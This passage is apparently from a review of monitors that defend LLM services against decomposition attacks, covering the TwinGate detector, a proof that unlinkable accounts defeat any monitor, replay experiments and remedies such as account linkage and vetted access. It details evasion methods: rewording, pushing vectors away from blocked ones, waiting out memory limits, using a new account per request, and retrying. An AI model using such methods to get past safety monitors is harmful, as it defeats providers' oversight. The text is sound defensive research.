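| TurnGate (Shen and colleagues) | The conversation and the undelivered reply | Before each reply | Better detection than earlier monitors |
| Ledger (Yang and colleagues) | Facts extracted from a long record | After reading the record | Gap of over 1.5 points, up from about zero |

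The results come from different tests, so they can't be ranked. More importantly, only the buffer tracks a user across conversations. The others are stateless, so they can check only one question at a time if an attacker opens a new conversation for each.

Monitoring can work very well within a single conversation. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) tested it on users who ask an image generator for a hateful story one harmless picture at a time. In one set-up, a monitor that read all the prompts so far caught 97.3% of hateful stories and wrongly flagged 1.82% of harmless ones. But the pictures have to fit together as a story, which gives the user some reason to stay in one conversation that someone collecting facts doesn't have. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks that take several turns, accordingly treats attacks spread over separate sessions as a class that a provider can detect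 only by linking the sessions and combining their contents.

### From one user to all conversations

Attackers have already used this approach outside the laboratory. In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign, which it called GTG-1002, whose operators used Claude to break into computer systems. According to Brown and colleagues' summary of the report, the operators divided each intrusion into many technical requests that looked plausible in isolation, and carried the context over from one session to the next. The campaign was therefore apparent only from the pattern of activity across requests. Anthropic identified the accounts involved and banned them.

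Brown and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that providers can act on whole accounts even when each prompt looks harmless. But Anthropic did not specify how the operators had divided their work among identities, so the case is weak evidence that a monitor with one history per user would have caught them, and even weaker evidence that it would have done so before they did any damage.

Patterns can also appear across people who have no visible connection. Clio, which Anthropic described in 2024, was an early tool for finding these patterns. It groups millions of conversation excerpts by similarity, with privacy protections for users, so analysts can study what large numbers of people are doing without starting from a suspect. Brown and colleagues note that Anthropic published no figures for how much abuse Clio finds or how often it is wrong, and that the tool wasn't designed to judge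 individual users.

Grouping by similarity works well for operations that repeat themselves, such as distillation from a template, but less well for decomposition, because the parts of one task can be about quite different things. A tool that sorted the factory questions by topic would put those about the lease under property, those about apprentices under recruitment and those about orders under sales. To bring them together, it would have to group questions by the purpose they might serve. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector to do this without any account labels.

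## TwinGate, a detector that works without account labels

TwinGate, published in April 2026, assumes that requests from all users arrive in one mixed stream and that an attacker scatters the parts of a harmful task through it. It also assumes that account, address and payment details can't show who sent a request, so it uses only the text of each request and a record of earlier ones.

Blacklight, the detector for altered images, also worked without account labels. It looked for near-copies of the same image, whereas TwinGate has to recognise different questions that serve the same purpose.

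### From text to vectors

An encoder is a neural network that turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers. TwinGate scales every vector to length 1, so only its direction matters. To compare two requests, it multiplies their vectors number by number and adds up the results. The sum, called the dot product, is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Ordinary encoders place texts on the same subject close together, which is little help here. The TwinGate paper gives the example of a script that goes through every folder on a disk. Many programmers need one, but it is also a component of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand money. An ordinary encoder would put a request for this script near other questions about folders and farther from a question about encryption.

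TwinGate therefore runs two encoders on every request. One is an ordinary encoder, left unchanged ("frozen"), whose vector represents the request's literal meaning. The other is DeBERTaV3, retrained so that its vector represents the purpose the request might serve.

### What the training pulls together

The retraining uses contrastive learning, in which an encoder learns by comparing examples. In the method from *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020), the encoder learns to place examples with the same label close together and examples with different labels far apart. TwinGate gives each harmful task its own label, shared by the complete task and all the parts that any model split it into.

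At each step, the encoder processes a batch $B$ of requests. For each harmful request $i$ in the batch, training tries to reduce

$$L_i=-\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{p\in P_i}\log q_{ip},\qquad\text{where}\quad q_{ip}=\frac{e^{\,z_i\cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{j\ne i}e^{\,z_i\cdot z_j/\tau}}.$$

$z_i$ is the vector of request $i$. $P_i$ is the set of other requests in the batch with the same label, $n_i$ is the size of $P_i$, and $p$ is a member of $P_i$. The index $j$ runs over all other requests in the batch, harmful or harmless. The temperature $\tau$ is a constant that controls how much a small difference in similarity matters. The fraction $q_{ip}$ compares $i$'s closeness to $p$ with its closeness to all other requests in the batch, so $L_i$ falls when related parts move together and everything else moves away.

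Suppose $\tau$ is 0.1 and a batch contains request $i$, one related part and one harmless request. If the related part has a similarity of 0.5 to $i$ and the harmless request has a similarity of 0.4, the fraction is 73% and $L_i$ is 0.31. If training changes the similarities to 0.8 and 0.1, the fraction rises to 99.9% and $L_i$ falls to about 0.001.

The total loss is the average over the harmful requests alone, a set written $B_{\text{mal}}$:

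$$L=\frac{1}{|B_{\text{mal}}|}\sum_{i\in B_{\text{mal}}}L_i.$$

This makes the method asymmetric. It pushes harmless and harmful requests apart, but doesn't pull harmless requests towards each other. If it did, coding questions, essays and small talk would collapse into one cluster, perhaps right beside the attacks. When the designers tried a symmetric version, detection became far worse.

Including the complete task in training pulls the vectors of its unrelated parts towards a common point. If each part ends up within 20 degrees of the complete task, any two parts are within 40 degrees of each other, a cosine similarity of at least 0.77. Leaving the complete tasks out of training made detection substantially worse. The test traffic never includes them, because an attacker who splits a task has no reason to send it whole.

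### How one decision affects the next

TwinGate stores both vectors of every request it has processed, along with its decision. When request $t$ arrives, with literal vector $s_t$ and purpose vector $z_t$, the system finds the closest match of each kind among the stored requests $j$:

$$m_{\text{sem}}=\max_j\,(s_t\cdot s_j),\qquad m_{\text{int}}=\max_j\,(z_t\cdot z_j).$$

It then decides in this order:

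1. If $m_{\text{sem}}$ is above a first threshold, the request repeats an old one, and TwinGate gives it the same decision as before.
2. Otherwise, if $m_{\text{int}}$ is above a second threshold, TwinGate blocks the request.
3. If neither applies, it lets the request through.

The first step protects popular questions from being wrongly blocked. If a thousand people ask how to sort a list, their questions have almost identical purpose vectors, and without this step the system could block everyone after the first. But once TwinGate has wrongly blocked a question, this step also blocks anyone who asks it again in nearly the same words.

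The second step searches all stored requests for a match. These must include requests that TwinGate allowed, because the first part of an attack normally has nothing to match and gets through. A block therefore means that two requests have similar purpose vectors, not that the request resembles a known attack. Training is supposed to make such similarity rare among harmless requests.

Suppose the manufacturer with the secret factory closure answers all enquiries through a chatbot protected by TwinGate. An outsider sends five questions, mixed in with thousands from other people that aren't close to any of them. No question is a literal repeat, and the second threshold is 0.80. The similarities in this table are invented:

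| Question | Similarity to earlier questions, in order | Highest | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Will you renew the factory's lease? | None | None | Allow |
| 2. Will the factory take apprentices next year? | 0.62 | 0.62 | Allow |
| 3. Which plant will fill orders after March? | 0.71, 0.76 | 0.76 | Allow |
| 4. Does the factory canteen need a new caterer? | 0.66, 0.84, 0.78 | 0.84 | Block |
| 5. Can I book a factory tour for May? | 0.74, 0.79, 0.86, 0.82 | 0.86 | Block |

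The evidence builds up because each stored question gives the next one another chance of a close match. TwinGate doesn't add the similarities together, whereas the monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) sums the highest suspicion scores in a group of related requests. The block comes rather late in this example, because the outsider already has three answers, which were enough in the earlier calculation to raise a 10% suspicion of a closure to 75%.

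TwinGate could require two matches above the threshold before it blocks. In the example it would then allow the fourth question and block the fifth. The designers tested stricter requirements of this kind, keeping false positives below 0.2%:

| Matches required | Harmful tasks with at least one request blocked | Average position of the first block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 2.65 |
| 2 | 73% | 3.40 |
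| 3 | 51% | 4.11 |

When TwinGate required only one match, the attackers it caught had received an average of 1.65 answers before their first block. The designers chose this rule partly because it is the simplest to run.

### Results on the designers' data

The designers built a collection of 3.62 million requests, with 8,600 harmful tasks and 250,000 harmless ones. They used several language models to split the harmful tasks into sets of requests, which served as the attacks in the training data. When they removed all the attacks generated by one of these models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, from training and tested TwinGate only on that model's attacks, detection was only slightly worse. TwinGate had therefore learned more than the patterns of one model, although a human attacker might split a task differently.

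On requests kept out of training, TwinGate caught over 76% of harmful tasks and wrongly blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. A task counted as caught if TwinGate blocked any one of its parts. This measure is generous, because the blocked part might be the last, or one that the attacker could replace.

At the same false positive rate, two detectors that judge each request separately, Llama Guard 3 and a model trained to recognise intent, caught far fewer tasks than TwinGate. A version of DecomposedHarm's monitor, which reads a window of recent requests, caught a similar share to TwinGate but wrongly blocked more than 10% of harmless requests. The comparison puts this older monitor at a disadvantage because it was designed to follow one conversation, and in mixed traffic its window presumably fills up with requests from unrelated users.

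A false positive rate of 0.2% is still high for a commercial service, at four times the rate that Anthropic measured for its final jailbreak classifier. The rate may also rise as more requests are stored, since one chance match is enough to block a request. If it were 0.2% with a million stored requests, and chance matches were independent, it would be about 1.2% with six million. The provider could raise the threshold to compensate, but would then miss more attacks.

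### Speed and memory

TwinGate reads only the request, so it can run while the main model is still processing the prompt. When its designers tested it on four Nvidia A100 processors with a million requests stored, it handled over 1,700 requests a second, and 99% of them took less than 0.3 seconds. The competing detectors, which use much larger models, handled about 200 a second on the same hardware.

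One processor could store six million requests. At seven million it ran out of memory, and the slowest 1% of requests took more than 0.84 seconds. At 1,700 requests a second, six million arrive in 59 minutes. If the system discarded its oldest entries, an attacker could therefore evade detection by waiting an hour between questions.

To prevent this, TwinGate merges similar old requests into single entries and favours the entries that new requests still match. The designers tested the method on traffic in which the parts of each attack were as far apart as possible. Detection held up when the store had room for 25% of all requests, but weakened noticeably at 15% and badly at 10%. If the 25% figure also holds for larger services, one receiving 1,700 requests a second would need about 1.1 billion entries to cover a month of traffic, over 180 times what one processor held.

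A large provider could probably afford that, but its customers might object. The designers say that indefinite storage conflicts with privacy principles. A customer with a zero data retention agreement might not accept a permanent store of vectors derived from its requests, even if the provider deletes the text.

### Attackers who know the system

TwinGate's designers tested it against adaptive attacks using CKA-Agent, a program that splits harmful tasks and adjusts its questions as it goes. CKA-Agent succeeded about 99% of the time without a defence and 9% of the time against TwinGate. When another language model reworded every question, success rose to 16%. It reached 18% when the attacker had a full copy of TwinGate's purpose encoder and used it to push each request's vector away from those already blocked. Hiding the harmful request among harmless text worked at most 10% of the time.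 Further attempts brought no meaningful improvement in any of the four main tests.

CKA-Agent did very badly against TwinGate, even though TwinGate missed almost a quarter of tasks in the main test. The designers explain that CKA-Agent makes many failed attempts, which all go into the store and make its later requests easier to match. A more careful attacker who sent only the necessary parts would leave fewer requests in the store to match against.

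An attacker might instead try to make TwinGate block honest users by filling its store with doctored versions of the questions those users are about to ask. In the designers' test, the attacker had the exact questions in advance, but the false positive rate stayed at about 0.2%. The doctoring moved the stored vectors too far from those of the clean questions to affect how TwinGate classified the clean questions.

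The designers also offer two mathematical arguments that evasion is difficult. To avoid a match, the parts of an attack must all point in directions at least an angle $r$ apart, where $r$ is the angle that corresponds to the second threshold. But to be useful, they must stay within some angle $R$ of the harmful goal. For small angles, the number of parts that fit is at most

$$n_{\max}\le\left(\frac{2R}{r}\right)^{d},$$

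where $d$ is the number of independent directions in which the vectors can vary. If $R$ equals $r$ and $d$ is 10, the limit is 1,024 parts, far more than most attackers would need. The formula rules out evasion only if training has squeezed $R$ down to half of $r$ or less, and the designers acknowledge that some evasion remains possible above that.

The paper's other argument is that suitable wording gets harder to find with each part. If each stored part rules out a fraction $\gamma$ of the remaining useful wordings, finding the $i$th part takes on the order of $1/(1-\gamma)^{i-1}$ tries. That number grows exponentially with $i$, but with $\gamma$ at 0.5 the fifth part would still take only about 16 tries, and an attacker can keep the number of parts small. The low success rates in the experiments are better evidence for TwinGate than either argument.

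### Strangers with similar questions

A more basic objection is that TwinGate looks for requests with a shared purpose, but a decomposition attack does harm only if one person or group receives the answers. Suppose five students who have never met are each writing about a different component of ransomware. One asks about searching folders, another about encryption, and so on. If an attacker sent the same five requests in the same order, TwinGate would compute the same vectors and make the same decisions. It can't block the attacker without also blocking some of the students, though each student has only one piece.

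The five factory questions could likewise come from a landlord, a school-leaver, a customer, a caterer and a tourist. None of them would learn about the closure, but the caterer and the tourist would be refused an answer. With a one-match rule, two strangers are enough to cause a false alarm. An attacker can also cause later refusals for other people, because anyone who repeats a blocked question is blocked too.

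The reported false positive rate doesn't measure how often this would happen. The harmless requests in TwinGate's tests came from harmless tasks and didn't include requests from unrelated users who wanted the same answers as the attackers. The tests also counted blocking part of a harmful task as correct, even if a student might have sent the same words.

Sun and colleagues, two of whom had helped design TwinGate, ran tests in August 2026 that included harmless requests from unrelated users for every piece of software an attacker needed. The tests allowed a defence to block at most 1% of these requests and 0.5% of ordinary traffic. An adapted version of TwinGate could meet both limits only by blocking nothing, so every attack succeeded.

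That result is weak evidence about the original system because the adaptation suited the task poorly. Sun and colleagues used TwinGate's published encoders without retraining them. The attack requests had a median length of 1,303 tokens, but the adapted system processed only the first 64. In the harmless requests, a standard introduction unrelated to the question took up over half of those 64 tokens. The adapted system also used a fast, approximate search, which found the true closest match for only 17% of the attack requests.

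They then repaired these faults by raising the encoders' input limit to 512 tokens, removing the introduction and using exact search. The repaired version could partly distinguish requests for the relevant software from ordinary traffic, with an AUC of 0.78. But its AUC for distinguishing attack requests from harmless requests for the same software was 0.50, no better than guessing.

It still couldn't block anything within the limits. Nearly all the attack requests and their harmless counterparts had a similarity of at least 0.999 to some earlier request, so no threshold worked. Settings that met only the 1% limit blocked 43% to 63% of ordinary traffic.

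The similarities may be very high partly because the test contained at least ten harmless versions of each request. Encoders retrained on long programming requests might spread such requests further apart and improve on 0.78. Retraining is much less likely to improve on 0.50, because the attacker and the stranger want the same software, and the person who will combine the answers can't be identified from the text of a request.

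## What no monitor can infer when identities cannot be linked

The repaired TwinGate could not distinguish attackers from unrelated users who wanted the same software. Sun and colleagues proved in the same August 2026 paper that every monitor has this problem if the attacker can use accounts that the provider cannot link.

A linkable group is a set of requests that the provider can connect, for example through an account, a payment card or their timing. An access coalition is one or more people who can combine the answers they receive. Someone who sends requests from five unrelated email addresses is one coalition spread over five groups. An office where ten people share a login is one group, but it contains ten coalitions if those people never compare answers. The harm depends on which answers a coalition can combine, but the provider knows only which requests it can link.

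### One record, two worlds

Suppose a harmful task needs three parts, A, B and C. One account asks for A, a second for B and a third for C. Nobody else asks for any of them, and the provider can't connect the accounts. They could belong to a single attacker who combines the answers, or to three students who never meet. The wording, times, account details and order of the requests are the same in both cases.

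Any monitor makes the same decisions in both worlds, provided that any random numbers it uses are the same in both. When the request for A arrives, the monitor has the same information in each world, so it makes the same decision. The provider's records are therefore still identical when the request for B arrives, and the monitor again makes the same decision. The same argument applies to C and to any number of further requests.

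If the monitor allows all three requests, the attacker completes the task in one world and nobody completes it in the other. If it blocks B, it stops an attack in one world and turns away an innocent student in the other. Blocking everything would stop the attack, but the monitor's operator still couldn't tell which world they were in.

In the factory example, each answer tripled the odds of a closure. Here the record is equally likely whether or not the trio belongs to an attacker, so it leaves the odds unchanged. A provider that thought one such trio in a thousand belonged to an attacker before studying the requests should still think so afterwards.

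The proof applies to attackers who leave no evidence linking their accounts, but many real attackers are careless. Sun and colleagues accept that similar wording, timing or routing can make accounts look related, and they allow a monitor to use all of this evidence. They show only that a provider can't rely on having it.

### Why more analysis of the same records doesn't help

A more capable model would not help the provider tell the two worlds apart, because the records are identical in both and anything computed from them would be identical too. This holds whether the provider converts the requests to vectors, summarises the history, inspects the model's activations, or drafts each answer and reads it before delivery, as TurnGate does. Even a monitor that kept learning from the traffic would end up with the same parameters in both worlds.

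This follows from a basic result in information theory, the data processing inequality, which implies that no calculation on data can add information about something the data doesn't reflect. Better analysis can tell the provider more about what A, B and C are for, and a filter may prevent harm by making an answer less useful, but neither reveals who will combine the answers.

The same gap affects an earlier guarantee. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov and colleagues also proposed that a provider limit how much an attacker can expect to learn about a forbidden answer over $k$ interactions. To enforce that limit, the provider has to know which interactions to count together, so an attacker with two unlinkable accounts gets $k$ interactions from each.

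### A defender with every advantage except one

To find the best result any monitor could achieve, Sun and colleagues imagine an ideal defender. It has the full history, exact labels for the linkable groups and unlimited computing power. It can also look up, without error, which part of which harmful task each request would supply. It doesn't know which requests will come next or who will combine the answers.

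No real monitor that works from the same records can do better than the ideal defender, because the ideal defender could ignore its advantages and copy the real monitor's decisions. If the ideal defender can't stop half of all attacks without blocking 5% of honest requests, no real monitor using those records can either.

The honest requests that matter most here come from users, like the three students, who ask for the same thing an attacker needs for one part of an attack. Sun and colleagues call these requests matched controls. Even the ideal defender can't tell them from the attacker's requests by their content.

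### One attempt at each part

Suppose 10 honest users want A, 20 want B and 50 want C, and an attacker sends one request for each. All the accounts are new. Blocking any one of the three stops the attack, and blocking A affects the fewest honest users. If the defender blocks every request for A, the attack always fails and 10 honest users, or 12.5% of the 80, get no answer. If the defender tosses a coin and blocks all requests for A only on heads, an average of five honest users get no answer and half the attacks succeed.

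No cleverer rule does better. The attacker's request for A could be any of the eleven, so a defender that blocks it with probability $r$ must expect to block $10r$ of the honest ones too. In general, the lowest possible rate of attack success is

$$\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{B}{D}\right),$$

where $B$ is the average number of honest requests that the defender blocks. $D$ is the number of honest requests for a task's least popular part, added up over all the tasks that the defender protects. In the example $D$ is 10. If the provider may block only 1% of the 80 honest requests, $B$ is 0.8 and 92% of attacks succeed.

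The defender does far better if honest users keep coming back through recognisable accounts. Suppose all the honest requests for A come from one software company, which has used the same account for years. The defender can block the first request for A from any account it hasn't seen before. That stops the attacker, whose account is new, and blocks only one of the company's requests, or 0.1% if the company sends a thousand.

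In the data that Sun and colleagues assembled, the ideal defender could stop every attack by blocking about 0.8% of matched requests when the honest users of each part shared one lasting account, but it had to block 17.5% when every honest user arrived through a new account. In the second case, a 1% limit on blocking would leave about 94% of attacks successful. The researchers also divided the honest users into groups at random in 800 ways. With the same 1% limit, a rule against new accounts typically left 80% of attacks successful, and between 36% and 91% in nine cases out of ten. Public data don't show which arrangement is closest to real traffic.

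A rule against new accounts also burdens every honest newcomer. Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analysed communities whose members can change their names freely. Members can keep one another honest by treating newcomers badly until they earn some trust. Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large community where people occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement produces much more cooperation. By that argument, suspicion of newcomers will last as long as people can change identities freely, even if the rule is better designed.

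### What retries change

Suppose an attack has four parts and the defence blocks each attempt with a 1% chance, independently. Without retries, the attack succeeds $0.99^4 = 96.1\%$ of the time. With one retry per part, a part is lost only if both attempts fail, which has a chance of 0.01%, so the attack succeeds $0.9999^4 = 99.96\%$ of the time. Much heavier blocking only postpones the result:

| Chance of blocking each attempt | One attempt per part | Two attempts | Five attempts |
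|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96.1% | 99.96% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 65.6% | 96.1% | 99.996% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 31.6% | 88.1% |

An ideal defender wouldn't make each decision independently. It could choose part A and refuse every attempt at it. But honest users retry too, and each of them then adds several blocked requests to the total. If everyone may try up to $R$ times and the defender may block a share $\beta$ of honest requests, the lowest possible rate of attack success becomes

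$$\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\beta}{d\,[R-(R-1)\beta]}\right),$$

where $d$ is the share of honest users who want the least popular part. (With several tasks, $d$ is again a sum over all of them.) In the example with 80 users, $d$ is 0.125. With a limit of 1%, attack success rises from 92% with one attempt to 96% with two and 98.4% with five. In the favourable case, where honest users share lasting accounts, Sun and colleagues calculate that it rises from zero to 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen.

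Those increases depend on counting blocked requests. If the provider instead limits the share of honest users who are refused at every attempt, $R$ drops out of the formula. The ideal defender could then keep attack success at zero in the favourable case, however often the attacker tried. Sun and colleagues give both formulas but base their conclusions on the one that counts blocked requests. Counting users seems at least as reasonable, because a customer refused five times in a row is worse off than one refused once, but hardly five times worse off.

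Retries weaken real defences for simpler reasons. An account is new only once, so a rule that blocks the first request from each new account will let the second one through. The attacker also learns from each decision which kind of request gets an answer, while the provider learns much less because it never finds out whether the person it refused was an attacker. If some form of request for each part occasionally gets through, a persistent attacker will eventually obtain them all. The provider can prevent this only by withholding at least one part from everyone, including honest users.

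### Ninety-one tasks

To measure how real monitors compare with these limits, Sun and colleagues invented 500 programming tasks with a harmful purpose, which they ran only in a sealed test environment. They used nine for development and checked the other 491 against their three conditions for a decomposition attack. A smaller model without safeguards divided each task into separate requests, one for each function in the finished program. Of the 491 tasks, 262 qualified; the rest did not because the commercial service's answers failed automatic tests, either separately or when assembled.

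The researchers next had language models rewrite each request for innocent settings, and kept only the rewrites whose answers passed the same tests. For 91 tasks, every function had at least ten of these matched requests. These tasks needed 365 functions, which the paper calls operations, and had 11,393 matched requests in total. The researchers also mixed in a large amount of unrelated traffic, much of it from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

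In each replay, one request for an operation belonged to the attacker and the others to honest users, and the roles rotated evenly. A monitor therefore couldn't succeed by learning how attack requests tend to be worded.

The researchers tested ten policies. One was no defence, eight were monitors that a provider could run, and one used perfect knowledge of which operation each request supplied. To count as usable, a policy had to stay within the limits already described for TwinGate, which were 1% of matched requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. The table gives the results with one attempt per operation, first for 20 families of tasks similar to those used to develop the monitors, then for 11 unfamiliar families.

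| Policy | Attack success, similar tasks | Matched requests blocked | Attack success, unfamiliar tasks | Matched requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Word-pattern classifier | 94.6% | 1.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian, a published safety classifier | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| TwinGate, adapted | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Clustering monitor, adapted from Brown and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
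| Running summary, adapted from DecomposedHarm's monitor | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Language model shown descriptions of harmful tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
| Ledger of neutral facts, adapted from Yang and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Matching against a list of known operations | 93.9% | 1.4% | 83.5% | 4.6% |
| Perfect knowledge of operations, one record for all users | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

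On the unfamiliar tasks, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt against every policy that stayed within both limits. Where matched requests were plentiful, every attack succeeded by the second attempt. The running-summary monitor stopped nearly every attack on these tasks, but only because it refused almost two-thirds of honest users who wanted the same operations.

Badly chosen thresholds explain part of this, because the researchers had set them on other tasks. When they used hindsight to pick the best thresholds for the unfamiliar tasks, the best monitor they could retest still let 96.3% of attacks through at the 1% limit, and none stopped every attack without blocking about 65% of matched requests.

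Four of the monitors had little chance of doing well because they relied on a language model that had only two billion parameters and read just the first 400 characters of each request. Nearly every matched request opened with the standard introduction that had also confused TwinGate, and this introduction was usually well over 400 characters long. In 2,488 of 2,491 test cases, the text the model read ended before the actual question. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about what a well-built monitor could recognise.

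The policy with perfect knowledge is better evidence because it makes no recognition errors. It keeps a single record of every operation released to anyone. Once its users together have received all but one of the operations for a task, it refuses the last one to everybody. This stops every attack but also blocks more than a fifth of matched requests. With a separate record for each linkable group, the policy blocked no honest users, but attackers with new accounts succeeded every time.

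### Retries and learning in the experiment

In one part of the experiment, the researchers looked for conditions in which a monitor could succeed. With one attempt per operation, the word-pattern classifier held attack success to 9% on average, and the monitor that matched requests against known operations held it to zero. After one reworded retry, attack success rose to about 99% against both.

A separate simulation measured how much an attacker gains by learning from the provider's decisions. Across 3,072 combinations of settings, an attacker who never changed approach had a median success rate of 47.2%. An attacker who knew only which of their own requests the provider had allowed or blocked reached 99.4%, close to the 99.8% achieved by one who knew from the start how likely each approach was to work.

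Learning from the provider's decisions gave the attacker almost no advantage on the unfamiliar tasks, because using a new account for every request already achieved nearly all the possible gain. Hiding those decisions would therefore have helped the provider very little on these tasks.

Monitors did better when few honest users made requests like the attacker's, so a provider has a better chance of protecting a rarely requested capability than a popular one. When there were about twelve matched honest requests for each attack request, no usable policy stopped even 1% of attacks. When there was only one, the running-summary monitor limited attack success to 40% at the first attempt and 84% with five attempts.

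### Is a 1% limit the right one?

The most pessimistic results depend on applying the 1% limit to matched requests alone. In the replays with retries, matched requests made up 0.061% of honest traffic. A policy that blocks a quarter of them and nothing else blocks about 0.016% of all honest requests, which is less than the 0.05% that Anthropic measured for its final jailbreak classifier. A provider that looked only at its overall refusal rate would think the policy with perfect knowledge had very little effect on honest users.

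Sun and colleagues reject this way of counting because adding unrelated traffic makes any policy look better without helping the people that policy refuses. They are right that an average can hide a lot of harm to a small group, but providers sometimes accept that harm. Anthropic's safeguards already turn away many professional biologists, and a provider might reasonably refuse a quarter of some specialists' requests if the alternative were a serious attack.

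The greater difficulty is that no provider has perfect knowledge, which would require a complete list of harmful tasks, every way to divide them, and a monitor that never misread a request. The nearest practical substitute is matching requests against known operations. If the threshold were chosen in hindsight and attackers had only one attempt per operation, this could stop every attack on the unfamiliar tasks while blocking about 0.09% of honest traffic. The result is encouraging, but the researchers supplied the list of operations, and a real attacker could try more than once.

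### A monitor that did catch divided attacks

The original clustering monitor from May 2026 did much better than the adapted version in the table. Brown and colleagues tested it on cyberattacks that several AI agents carried out from separate accounts, hidden among harmless conversations. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8% of attacks and refused something in 1.47% of the harmless conversations. A monitor that read each conversation separately caught 55% at the same false alarm rate. When the ratio was ten to one, the clustering monitor caught 81% to 87%, and the monitor that read conversations separately caught 75% at a similar false alarm rate.

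The monitor worked because the pieces of an attack had something in common, even when each looked like ordinary engineering. It also caught repeated jailbreaks, because the people testing it reused variations of the same attempt under different user names, as real attackers often do. Brown and colleagues still say that their monitor doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker who works hard enough can disguise the pieces.

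The two studies are compatible. The harmless conversations in the May tests were ordinary coding and web tasks, so the monitor could do better by detecting clusters of requests that looked like hacking. In the August tests, honest users wanted the same operations as the attacker, so that clue disappeared. A false alarm rate of 1.47% is also about three times the limit that Sun and colleagues set for unrelated traffic. They recommend that anyone who reports success with a stateful defence include honest users of this kind, and measure what happens after retries and with new accounts. Without such users in the test, a monitor that only refuses a subject can appear to identify attackers.

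### How common such attacks could be

All of this applies only to tasks that an attacker can divide into permissible parts. About half of the 491 tasks qualified, but this is not evidence of the share among harmful tasks in general, because the researchers designed each task with separate parts that a computer could test. A fraud that depends on one persuasive conversation, or an attack that requires constant adjustment to a live target, may be harder to divide. When Brown and colleagues looked for suitable biology questions in 2025, only about 1% of their candidates met all the conditions.

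The honest traffic was artificial too. Language models wrote the matched requests by rewording the attacker's, so the study does not measure how many real customers want the same functions in a given week. Sun and colleagues present their results as evidence of how the limits work, and do not estimate how often attackers exploit them.

### Linking people and pricing accounts

Sun and colleagues suggest several ways to restore a defence, each of which gives the provider new evidence or restricts what attackers can do. The most direct is reliable linkage, which would let the provider keep one record for all of the attacker's accounts and block the last part without affecting other users.

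Linking accounts may be getting easier. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) tested whether AI agents can connect the same person's pseudonymous accounts across different platforms or times. The best agents could already identify some account holders without human help. A provider could use similar methods to link its customers' accounts. But an attacker can have a model write the requests, which would remove much of the personal style that these methods depend on. Honest customers who write in their own words would then be easier to identify than the attacker. The study also lists stalkers among the likely users of these tools.

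Another remedy is to make identities harder to create. Douceur proved in *The Sybil Attack* that a system with no central authority can't reliably stop one participant from posing as many. The system can demand proof of effort, such as solving a puzzle, but a participant with $\rho$ times the resources of the weakest honest one can support at least $\rho$ identities. If the system doesn't test all identities at once, the participant can reuse the same resources to support any number of them.

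An AI company is a central authority, so it can avoid this result by checking identity documents. Email addresses and card numbers aren't enough, because other organisations decide who gets them. Douceur warns that a system that depends on someone else's checks can lose its protection when those checks change.

The cost of an extra identity may also be lower than it looks. *Identity Amortization* (2026) examines what each additional identity really costs an attacker who shares resources among several. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Identity Creation*, argue that a system should charge for keeping identities active as well as for creating them. They want $s$ identities over $T$ periods to cost at least

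$$\frac{sT}{A}$$

times what one honest participant pays per period, where $A$ measures the attacker's advantage. Their method makes each identity complete a calculation in every period whose steps have to run one after another, so that extra hardware gives little benefit. On ordinary processors they put $A$ between 2 and 8. Keeping 1,000 identities active for 30 periods would then cost at least as much as 3,750 periods of honest participation, even with $A$ at 8.

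Costs like these hurt a distiller far more than someone who divides up a single task. In the tests on unfamiliar tasks, an attack with no defence in place took an average of 3.45 requests, each from a new account. If an account cost $100, a distiller with 25,000 accounts would pay $2.5 million, while someone dividing up one task would pay an average of $345. A price high enough to deter the second attacker would exclude many honest customers. Friedman and Resnick make the same objection to entry fees, which keep out people who would gain only a little from joining.

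A different proposal is for a trusted body to give each person one anonymous certificate that can't be replaced. The provider could recognise a returning customer without learning their name, and a banned customer couldn't start again under a new identity. This would offer much of the benefit of linkage with less loss of privacy. However, three people with genuine certificates could still share their answers, and someone could buy or steal a certificate.

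### Restricting who gets an answer and what they can do with it

With scoped authorisation, a provider releases a capability only to customers it has approved for a particular purpose. This deliberately creates the favourable case, in which honest users have lasting, recognisable accounts and strangers stand out.

OpenAI has built a system of this kind for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced the pilot in February 2026, and the programme is now called Daybreak. OpenAI bases each applicant's access on factors including their identity, the risks and the intended use. According to it-daily's *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners*, members also accept continuous monitoring and a binding agreement, and since 1 September 2026 they have had to use hardware security keys, which make an account harder to steal or share. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders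 a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been getting high refusal rates from leading models, so the programme also helps some honest users whom ordinary safeguards turn away.

Daybreak is designed for requests that the standard safeguards refuse, but a decomposition attack uses requests that they allow. To stop such an attack, OpenAI would have to require approval for at least one ordinary-looking part of every harmful task it wanted to prevent. That may be acceptable for an unusual function that few customers need, but it would be unreasonable for searching folders or encrypting a file.

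Sun and colleagues also mention delayed verification but do not work out a design. Presumably, the provider would withhold an answer, or permission to use it, until it had checked what the customer was doing. A day's delay might be tolerable for a dangerous specialist function, but few programmers would accept it for everyday code.

Finally, a provider can control how customers use an answer. It could run a program on its own servers and return only the result, so the customer never has the code to combine with anything else. For example, an accountant who needs 10,000 files renamed doesn't need the script itself. The provider could also check which files the script accesses, which is evidence that requests don't contain. This works only for answers the provider can carry out itself, and many customers want the code to put in their own products.

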